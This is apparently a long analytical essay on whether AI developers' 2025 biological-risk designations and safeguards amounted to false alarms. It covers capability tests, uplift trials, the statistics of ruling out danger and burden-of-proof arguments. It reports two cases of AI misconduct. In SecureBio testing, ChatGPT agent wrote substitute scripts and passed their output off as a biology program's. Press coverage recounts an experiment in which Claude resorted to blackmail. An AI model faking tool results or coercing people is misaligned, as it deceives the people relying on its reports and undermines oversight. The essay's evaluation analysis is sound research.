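SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for several developers, found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 where it could search widely and combine what it read. On ten very hard questions that depend on finding the right publications, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The testers thought this ability gave the agent some new uses that would particularly help a malicious person. The agent was also better than o3 at identifying which courses of action would do the most harm for the least effort. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent got none right.

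It was also an unreliable assistant. When SecureBio asked it to use a biological design program, it could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts a version of the model without refusals for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and good judgment. Even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars because of some of the model's mistakes. The experts were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept going anyway.

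ChatGPT agent's scores were similar to o3's, so if it was capable enough to need the safeguards, o3 may have needed them too, and OpenAI acted late. Alternatively, o3 may have been comfortably below the threshold, but then ChatGPT agent was probably not far above it. It is hard to tell which from the o3 system card, because OpenAI did not state in the biology section which results would have made o3 a High-capability model. The difference matters less in practice because OpenAI had already given o3 an early version of the same safeguards.

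### The novice quizzes

One of OpenAI's published tests involved novices. The company hired contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not in biology. After at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, they each took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for only one.

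On the abrin quiz, people without the agent scored 44.7 per cent on average, and people with it scored 50.5 per cent. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it. Each average came from 33 to 48 people.

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. If the typical spread is 20 points, an effect of 0.6 is a gap of 12 points. OpenAI called an effect of 0.6 large, although by the usual convention it falls between medium and large. OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 and got *p*-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

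The high *p*-values mean that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, about 95 per cent of studies like the abrin one, and about 99 per cent of studies like the anthrax one, would have found a bigger gap than OpenAI did. This is fairly good evidence that the agent did not have an effect that large on quiz scores, but a study of this size could easily have missed a modest one.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the model had High capability, because OpenAI ran the quizzes on a pre-release version of the product, not one without refusals. OpenAI later cited the study as a safeguard test. Low scores may mean that the model had little help to give, or that the safeguards kept it from giving more. The two companies' results do not contradict each other, because Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trial and so measured how much help its model could give, while OpenAI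 measured how much help a novice could get from its product.

### GPT-5 and readiness

OpenAI's next designation was even more openly a precaution. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) states that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that OpenAI was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might make it more capable.

The test results fit that description. SecureBio found that versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 without refusals were broadly similar in capability. On SecureBio's virology test, the standard gpt-5-thinking model scored 41.4 per cent and o3 scored 42.0 per cent. Human experts averaged 22.6 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. The standard model was a little worse than o3 on questions about human pathogens, a little better on the hardest general biology questions, and one percentage point better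 on a new OpenAI test of fixing laboratory errors.

In April, OpenAI had also described its models as "on the cusp", but it decided not to designate o3. In August it designated gpt-5-thinking, which had similar scores and which it described with the same phrase. The company had become more cautious about models near the threshold, and it was partly practising for the next one. If nobody ever builds a weapon with gpt-5-thinking, that will not contradict what OpenAI wrote about it in that passage.

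### Disclaimers and headlines

The companies' staff were less guarded when they spoke for themselves, though they still included the caveats. Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He also said in the interview, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic felt only that Opus 4 was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk.

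Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further on social media after the launch of ChatGPT agent. He called the idea that models offer only what people could find by searching "definitely not true today" and wrote that "the risk is very real". He said OpenAI "can't say for sure" whether ChatGPT agent could help a novice do severe biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His colleague Keren Gu repeated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

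Headline writers mostly reported the danger without the uncertainty. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported Barak's and Gu's caveats for Fortune, but the headline presented the model as already able to help with biological weapons. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence of that ability. Nolan also wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which presents a precaution as a finding.

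The first sentence of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the model "might" raise the risk, but the headline dropped "might". A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) had covered the June forecast. Axios noted that OpenAI had given no exact date, but "imminent" turned out to be a fair description of the designation's timing.

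Some coverage of Opus 4 was confused. After describing the experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail, Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create...* reported that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". The activation concerned weapons, not blackmail. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a more natural account, in which evaluators found that the model might help novices and this triggered ASL-3. That matches the system card but leaves out the earlier plan. The Decoder, a technology news site, accurately reported that it was unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required ASL-3, but that activating it early let Anthropic test and refine the safeguards.

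Three of these headlines use the verb "warns", so people who learned of the designations from the news saw them presented as warnings. Kaplan and Barak contributed to that impression by supplying alarming quotations. But people who remember the headlines will hold the companies to a stronger claim than their documents make.

### What the companies asserted, denied and left open

Anthropic said that Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some weapons-related tasks but still far from being able to help a state programme. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed CBRN-3, and it left open whether further testing would show that it had. It also said it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

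OpenAI said that its models were improving in small steps near the High threshold and that some would cross it. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking had done so, and it did not specify at which step a model would cross.

Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weak sense. In making the designations, the companies warned that a dangerous ability might be present, not that it was present, let alone that an attack was coming. To show that a designation was a false alarm, a critic needs the stronger reading, which neither company's documents support.

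The record also weakens the charge that developers make bold claims first and qualify them only when nothing happens. Kaplan gave his caveat in the same interview as his remark about COVID, and Barak published his alongside his claim that the risk was real, so neither waited to see whether an attack would follow.

Critics can still test Barak's claim, made without hedging, that models now offered more than people could find by searching. If novices with an unrestricted model did no better than novices with a search engine, he would have been wrong about that, but OpenAI's designation would still be a reasonable response to what the company knew in July 2025.

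## What counts as a false alarm

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the flock when he knows there is no wolf. The villagers run to help and discover the trick. He does it again, and when a wolf finally comes, they ignore him and lose their sheep. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. The villagers had no good reason to believe the boy's shouts, because he shouted whether or not there was a wolf.

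Premise 3 of the crying-wolf argument counts any warning as a false alarm if the danger is absent. This groups the boy who cried wolf with people who did something quite different.

### Lies, mistakes, odds and precautions

A more honest boy might see a large dog at dusk, mistake it for a wolf and shout. The villagers may doubt his eyesight, but he has not lied to them. Another boy might hear rustling and call out that there is a one in twenty chance of a wolf. If the villagers find no wolf, they have not caught him in a mistake, because he told them a wolf was unlikely. A cautious boy might say nothing and shut the sheep in a pen every night.

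An AI safeguard activated as a precaution can waste money, but it can't be a false alarm, because taking a precaution doesn't mean predicting harm. A driver who fastens a seat belt isn't predicting a crash, and nobody accuses a school's architect of crying wolf because the fire doors have never had to stop a fire.

"We cannot rule it out" does not fit neatly under any one of these. Taken literally, it means that the developer's tests were not strong enough to show that the model was below the threshold. That could be a lie, if the developer had such evidence and hid it, or a mistake, if staff had misread their results. Either fault would have existed on the day of the announcement, so a year without observed harm afterwards could not create or remove it.

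The phrase "cannot rule out" also suggests a probability. People rarely say they cannot rule something out unless they think it is likely enough to matter, so a listener may fairly hear a probability with the number left out. Switching on the safeguards, however, was a precaution. Kaplan told TIME that when Anthropic was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". The 2025 designations therefore combined a vague statement of odds with a precaution. Neither company had claimed that the danger was present, and both said so in their disclaimers.

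Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, retold the fable to show how people can misjudge a warning given as a probability. A boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find nothing and decide that he is an alarmist whose probabilities are wrong. The next day he hears rustling in the bushes and gives the same warning, but only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The boy had protested that he never said there was a wolf, only that the chance was "low, but high enough" to justify a trip that might be wasted.

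The villagers were certainly wrong to conclude much from the first two quiet days. If the boy's figure of 5 per cent was right each time, there was a 90 per cent chance that both days would pass without a wolf. After about 60 such warnings and no wolf, though, they could reasonably have concluded that 5 per cent was too high, because if he was right, the chance of such a long run was less than one in twenty.

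Woods's story is less helpful on how the boy arrived at 5 per cent. On the later days he had at least heard something, but the villagers needed to ask him what it was, because a boy who shouted the same number every morning out of nervousness would have sounded exactly the same.

### When a precaution pays

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how likely a wolf must be before the villagers should respond, using a method that meteorologists use to decide when a forecast is worth acting on. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Running costs $60 and staying at home risks losing $600. If running always saves the sheep, the villagers should go whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 per cent. A boy who follows this rule perfectly could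 therefore raise the alarm when there is no wolf as often as nine times in ten.

Safeguards on an AI model do not always save the sheep, so the rule needs another term. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model without the safeguards would lead to a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it did. Let *C* be the cost of the safeguards and *e* the share of the harm that they prevent. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, the developer pays *C* whatever happens and still faces the harm that gets through, which is (1 − *e*)*pL*. The safeguards are worth having if

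*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

If the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent half of a catastrophe's 1,000-unit loss, then *C*/(*eL*) is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), and acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

Suppose safeguards are activated 1,000 times right at that margin, at a total cost of 1,000 units. Without safeguards, two of the models would have led to catastrophes. The safeguards prevent one of these, which saves 1,000 units, exactly their total cost. In about 998 cases, there would have been no catastrophe even without safeguards. A critic who counted only outcomes would call nearly all of these activations false alarms, although every judgement behind them was sound.

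The figure of 998 applies only to models that barely meet the threshold for activating safeguards. If developers also activated them for models with a much higher probability of harm, a smaller share of activations would prove unnecessary. By Roulston and Smith's formula, if the boy's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent and he shouts at anything above 10, he is "wrong" 45 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for shouts right at the threshold.

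The probability of harm, *p*, is much lower than the probability that the model is capable of helping someone cause it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon, and a 1 per cent chance that such a model, released without safeguards, would lead to a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 0.2 per cent, the same margin as before. Of the 1,000 models, 200 would be as capable as the developers feared, and 198 of those would still never have hurt anyone.

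Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why the body overreacts. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise in the grass. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. At that level, 99 per cent of its escapes will be false alarms "that are nonetheless normal".

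Nesse does call them false alarms, which gives the critics some support. In signal detection, the study of decisions made on uncertain signals, a false alarm is any response made when the danger is absent, so premise 3 is almost true by definition. But a false alarm in this sense does not show that the detector is bad, so premise 5, that repeated false alarms justify discounting later alarms, does not follow. The critics' argument works only if "false alarm" means a response without the danger in premise 3 and a blameworthy error in premise 5. Even in the technical sense, a response is a false alarm only if the danger was absent. A lack of harm does not show that, since a lion may be in the grass and not attack.

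Precautions also depend less than warnings on public trust. Roulston and Smith went on to model villagers who stop responding as false alarms pile up. In their simplest version, the boy does best to keep quiet until he is about 58 per cent sure there is a wolf, even if running up the hill takes almost no effort, because nobody will come if he shouts more often. This is a good argument for restraint in public warnings. It has much less force against a developer's own safeguards, because a classifier blocks a dangerous answer whether or not the public believes in the danger.

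### Large stakes and thin evidence

The rule is easy to abuse. The loss is in the denominator, so the probability needed to justify a precaution shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. If *L* is a billion in the example above, safeguards are justified once the probability of catastrophe reaches two in a billion. Kaplan told TIME that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas "we just saw COVID kill millions". With stakes like that, a developer could defend nearly any restriction, and a government could use the same calculation to justify restricting search engines or biology textbooks.

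Pascal's wager raises a version of this problem. It argues that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God, however unlikely it is that God exists. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can learn to reason tolerably well about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. The 0.2 per cent in the example is one in 500, which is well within the range people can learn to reason about, but it may still be a guess.

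Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". A forecaster can support a number with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement, and they thought that forecasts of human extinction from AI rested only on personal judgement.

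A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. Under a common scoring method, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which was better. So a developer could exaggerate small risks for decades without anyone being able to prove it from the results. In the worked example, if the true probability is 0.02 per cent and the developer believes it is 0.2 per cent, its safeguards cost ten times what they are worth, but it would look exactly like a developer that had judged the risk correctly.

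This is the critics' best point, and it means that high stakes alone don't justify a precaution without some evidence for *p*. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction and government policy, and they allowed that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. The biology designations also rested on more than personal judgement. Both companies had tested what their models could do, and Anthropic had compared people who used Opus 4 with people who did not. However, the companies lacked good evidence for the other part of *p*, the chance that someone would use a capable model to carry out an attack.

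To keep a huge *L* from settling every argument, a developer can also follow Hansson (2011), who recommends in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* that anyone faced with a mere possibility look for other possibilities pointing in the opposite direction. A classifier that blocks dangerous questions might also block a vaccine researcher working on a disease that could kill millions. Once *C* includes that small chance of disaster, the developer can no longer justify a safeguard merely by imagining a worse attack and has to ask which disaster its evidence makes more likely.

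Critics also object to the publicity, since people who buy insurance don't usually publicize the risk. Anthropic's chief scientist talked to a magazine about engineered viruses on the day the model went on sale, and a company that does this is making a claim to the public as well as protecting itself.

The critics are right that the insurance defence covers the safeguards but not the interviews, whose claims people can check like any others. Kaplan said that Anthropic's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make something like COVID. He misled the public if the modelling didn't suggest that, however sensible the safeguards were. If it did, the lack of an attack does not contradict him, because he said only that this was possible.

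### When a precaution becomes a false alarm

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. To count a case, they required "high confidence" in later evidence that the danger was absent. Only four of 88 alleged cases qualified. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

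Four out of 88 makes precaution look somewhat better than it should, because every unsettled case counts in the regulators' favour. One of the four was the 1977 American decision to require a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not seem to apply to humans. Hansen and Tickner counted the label as unnecessary but thought it justified at the time, because nobody could have known that rats were a special case.

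Another case was the swine flu programme of 1976. After a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one of them died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner did not think the decision was obviously wrong, given that a similar virus had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919.

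The officials' statements to one another are harder to defend. Privately, most of the experts who recommended making the vaccine put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not argue over these figures at their meeting. Five days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that there would be a major epidemic and projected a million American deaths. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticised the wording that had reached Mathews, which described a "strong possibility" but left the probability unknown. They wanted experts to put numbers on their judgements, because people who give different numbers have to explain why.

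The experts' caution and Mathews's note concerned the same virus, and no epidemic came that winter. Only Mathews raised a false alarm in the sense that should reduce trust, because he overstated the probability of an epidemic given the evidence then available, and he would have done so even if one had come.

The same test applies to the designations. A critic would have to show that, given the results Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2025, the danger was too unlikely to justify the safeguards, or that the companies described it as likelier than those results allowed. If a later trial found that Opus 4 was useless to novices, the safeguards would have proved unnecessary, as the saccharin label did. Anthropic would deserve blame for the decision only if it already had that result in May 2025 or could easily have obtained it.

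## Why danger is harder to rule out than to suspect

In May 2025 Anthropic could not easily have shown that Opus 4 was useless to novices. One worrying result is enough to raise suspicion about a model, but to clear the model, testers have to consider all the ways someone might get dangerous help from it. But because nobody can test weapon-making from start to finish, a developer can also nearly always find a reason to say that a model has not crossed a threshold.

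### One success and any number of failures

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can guide novices through a difficult stage of growing a virus. If novices with the model succeed and similar people without it fail, the model can help. If twenty novices with the model fail, the developer learns only that those people failed with those prompts and tools. Another novice might succeed by asking better questions or connecting the model to better software.

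*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failing one does not set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance. The paper's example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

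Meta had relied on the weaker results to rule out dangerous hacking ability. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of the developers' safety tests, Stein-Perlman (2025) thought Meta's conclusion was correct but its reasoning "totally wrong". Stein-Perlman also found that Google DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research, but about 0.72 when the company gave it several attempts.

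*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that developers treat every result as a lower bound and leave a margin for what they may have missed. This is sensible, but a developer that does this will sometimes put safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

Barnett and Thiergart explain how developers could still, in principle, rule out misuse. A developer only needs to know what attackers could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model and still fail, attackers will probably fail too. Testers have some advantages, such as versions of the model that never refuse and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks, but they lose much of this lead if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs, though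 perhaps not states, but that the tests of 2024 were not good enough to rule out misuse.

The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2025 concern people with only basic training, which is the easier case. So a developer that says it cannot rule out help to novices is describing the limits of its current tests, and better tests could change the answer.

### How little a small trial can exclude

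Even a perfectly run trial leaves some risk open, and statisticians can calculate how much. Suppose *n* novices use a model to attempt a laboratory task and all of them fail. If each had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all would fail was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. At any higher rate, more than 95 out of 100 such trials would have at least one success.

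*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody has a particular side effect. It warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug never causes that side effect.

If 100 novices all fail, the upper bound on a novice's chance of success is about 3 per cent. If ten similar people later tried the same task and each had a 3 per cent chance, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, the developer would have to test about 3,000 novices and see them all fail. The bound also covers only people like those in the trial who use the model in the same way, not an attacker who finds a better method.

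Measuring uplift is harder still, because some people will succeed without the model. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 per cent chance of detecting one that isn't there. If a trial has ten people in each group, and a quarter of people succeed without help, it would meet those standards only if the model raised the success rate from 25 per cent to about 83 per cent, by a standard formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025). Gan recommends exact tests for small samples, and with Fisher's exact test, the usual choice, the success rate would have to reach about 92 per cent.

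With that test, a trial of this size would fail about nine times in ten to detect a model that doubled the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent. Detecting a doubling reliably would take nearly 60 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 25 to 35 per cent would take about 330. These figures do not apply directly to Anthropic's planning trial, which had groups of eight to ten, because it averaged marks for written plans instead of counting successes.

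A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence on whether the model helps. Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that about half of scientific papers wrongly report such results as showing no effect. Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible should use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether their data rule out an effect that large or larger.

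For example, a developer might want to rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points or more. If a quarter of people succeed without the model, and the model gives no help, the developer would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift that large. Someone also has to choose the 10-point figure, since neither company's threshold includes a number.

Proving that a small uplift exists takes hundreds of people, just as ruling one out does. A very large uplift would show up in a small trial, but such a trial cannot exclude a modest one. A developer that considers even a modest uplift dangerous therefore cannot rule it out without a large trial.

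### Why a good score settles less than a bad one

Developers mostly rely on quicker tests than these. Ho and Berg reviewed biology testing at eight developers and found that benchmarks, which are sets of questions a computer can mark, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said publicly whether they had tested their models for biological risk.

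Ho and Berg thought a poor score on a benchmark was a good sign, but a high score was "highly ambiguous". A benchmark typically measures something an attacker would need, but which would not be enough to make a weapon. A model that cannot work out on paper why a virology experiment failed is unlikely to be much help to a novice in a laboratory, but even one that can may be little help, because the novice also has to carry out the work.

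The best benchmark Ho and Berg found was the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions cover practical problems that are hard to look up. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, about twice the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this lent some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, but were reluctant to infer real uplift from a question-and-answer test. They trusted some other benchmarks less. In one, models must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could simply download the correct protocol.

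This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's point about upper bounds. A poor score makes danger less likely only if the testers tried hard to get a good one, and even then it doesn't rule danger out.

Benchmarks can therefore help rule out danger from a weak model but not from a strong one. Once a model outscores experts, its developer loses the easiest evidence of safety to obtain, but the high score isn't strong evidence of danger. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not clearly rule out the risk for Opus 4, though it had done so for every earlier model. Ho and Berg suspected that the loss of benchmark evidence was part of the reason.

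Outsiders can't inspect most of the other tests. Ho and Berg accepted that developers must keep some details secret, because a full account could help an attacker. But the reports also left out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg largely had to take the developers' word for the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting standard. None of the three reports gave a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks or fully described how testers had tried to get the model to perform as well as it could.

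Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggests no progress. On the harder version, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

Ho and Berg also took the sceptics' main objections seriously. The tests did not measure the manual skill people acquire in a laboratory, and they barely covered the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped one without attracting attention. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not rule this out either.

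A developer that finds a dangerous ability has to build safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers, so it has a reason to test or report too little. That complicates the crying-wolf argument. Sacks and other critics see an incentive to exaggerate, since fear brings publicity and perhaps favourable regulation. Both incentives may be real, and outsiders who can't see the tests can't easily tell which is stronger.

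### One missing step

No responsible developer can ask volunteers to build and release a biological weapon to test whether its model helps them do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives this as an example of the limits of testing. Testers can instead check whether a model helps someone pass an exam about synthesising a pathogen, but the result is only indirect evidence of whether an amateur could make such a weapon with AI.

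All the evidence is therefore about parts of the process, while the threshold is usually about the whole. A developer needs evidence that the model's help would take someone all the way to a weapon to show that the model has crossed the threshold, but can argue that it hasn't by naming just one step where the model falls short or where nobody knows how well it would do. Even an honest developer can keep concluding that its evidence suggests the model has crossed the threshold but isn't enough to show it, which is one argument for setting warning levels below the main threshold.

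Anthropic's recent decisions about CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, show how hard it can be to rule out danger. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, had not crossed CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same finding for the later Mythos 5.1 because it judged that the model could not functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. It held this view "with some uncertainty".

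The reasoning may well be correct. If attackers are held back by a lack of rare expertise, a model that cannot supply it is not enough to enable an attack. But the conclusion depends heavily on the model lacking that expertise, and Anthropic was not certain that the model lacked it. The company did not base its safeguards on the finding alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

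### Who has to prove it

The Opus 4 planning trial could have supported a decision either to activate safeguards or to hold off. Every participant made at least one critical error, so a developer that required proof of danger could have said that the model had not crossed the threshold. But the average score was close to the mark that worried Anthropic, and a developer that required proof of safety could have said that it had not found any. Anthropic's 2025 policy required proof of safety, and the company activated ASL-3.

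Courts have long had to decide cases in which neither side can prove its point. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the burden of proof determines which party bears the consequences when a fact remains unproven. Each side must usually prove its own claims, but there are exceptions, such as those that protect consumers and other weaker parties. Courts can use these rules to reach a decision without establishing whether the disputed fact is true.

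There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is dangerous. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, and no manufacturer can prove that one will never happen. If suspicion were enough to justify restrictions, any new tool could be restricted indefinitely. The biologist who complained about Anthropic's "fear-mongering" wanted advocates of special rules to show that AI was unusually dangerous, just as a court would expect most claimants to prove their case.

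The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument about AI and human extinction. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who speculate for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. He concludes that society should "take the plunge".

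The writer Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. Alexander's best example comes from the start of the COVID pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied this yet, but the doctors treated the lack of studies as a reason not to worry.

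Alexander also denies that uncertainty proves danger. He says people who cannot prove something should make their best guess, usually based on how often similar things have turned out to be true. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most drugs don't. The same reasoning gives sceptics a reasonable starting point on biological weapons, since amateurs with search engines and textbooks have hardly ever made them. Their opponents can answer that an AI that patiently corrects a novice's mistakes is not much like a textbook. Alexander notes that this kind of dispute is called "reference class tennis" and says the past cannot settle it until someone explains why one comparison is better.

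A more practical reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several proposals for regulation that would make developers bear the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more about their models than regulators do. Anthropic could test a version of Opus 4 that never refused, but a member of the public who suspected the model was dangerous could not. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could avoid safeguards by running few tests and publishing little.

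The burden of proof can differ between decisions. A developer can reasonably require proof of safety before it goes without its own safeguards, since these are narrow and it can remove them later. A developer that tells the public that its model *can* help people make weapons should have to support that claim. A government that wants to restrict a whole field of research needs even stronger evidence, because scientists can't easily avoid the harm if the restriction is a mistake.

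Critics who call a designation a false alarm are claiming that the danger was absent, and the usual burden of proof would require them to show that. They would face the same difficulties as the developer, including the need for large trials and the chance that a better prompt would change the result. Critics can fairly argue for a different policy because the developers never proved the danger, but that lack of proof does not show that the alarm was false.

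### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic still faced this problem after it activated ASL-3. In February 2026 it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but its uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

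Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company still lacked "compelling evidence" that the risk was high, despite considerable effort and more than nine months after it activated the safeguards. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" at which developers could still prevent serious danger and the evidence would already persuade everyone else. He feared that if Anthropic slowed down on its own in this "grey zone" of inconclusive evidence, people would mostly think it was crying wolf.

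Karnofsky's admission partly supports the sceptics, because nine months of effort might well have produced clearer signs if Opus 4 had given novices enormous help. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow its work if it had declared that a model had reached the higher thresholds. Karnofsky said he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Outsiders should therefore worry more about false reassurance when a threshold places a heavier burden on the developer.

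The reports that developers published between April and June 2025 already showed signs of this difficulty. Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not justified their claims that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous biological abilities. Stein-Perlman wrote that o3's strong results "certainly don't seem to rule it out". Anthropic often noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

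Google DeepMind's case was even weaker. The company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks, but it published scores from only six multiple-choice tests and did not compare them with human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

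By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that the companies had claimed the previous generation lacked such abilities but "certainly didn't show that". A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do anything dangerous, or because its safeguards would hold even if it could. The companies switched from the first argument, which they had supported poorly, to the second, for which Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence.

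## Whether a designation can be shown wrong

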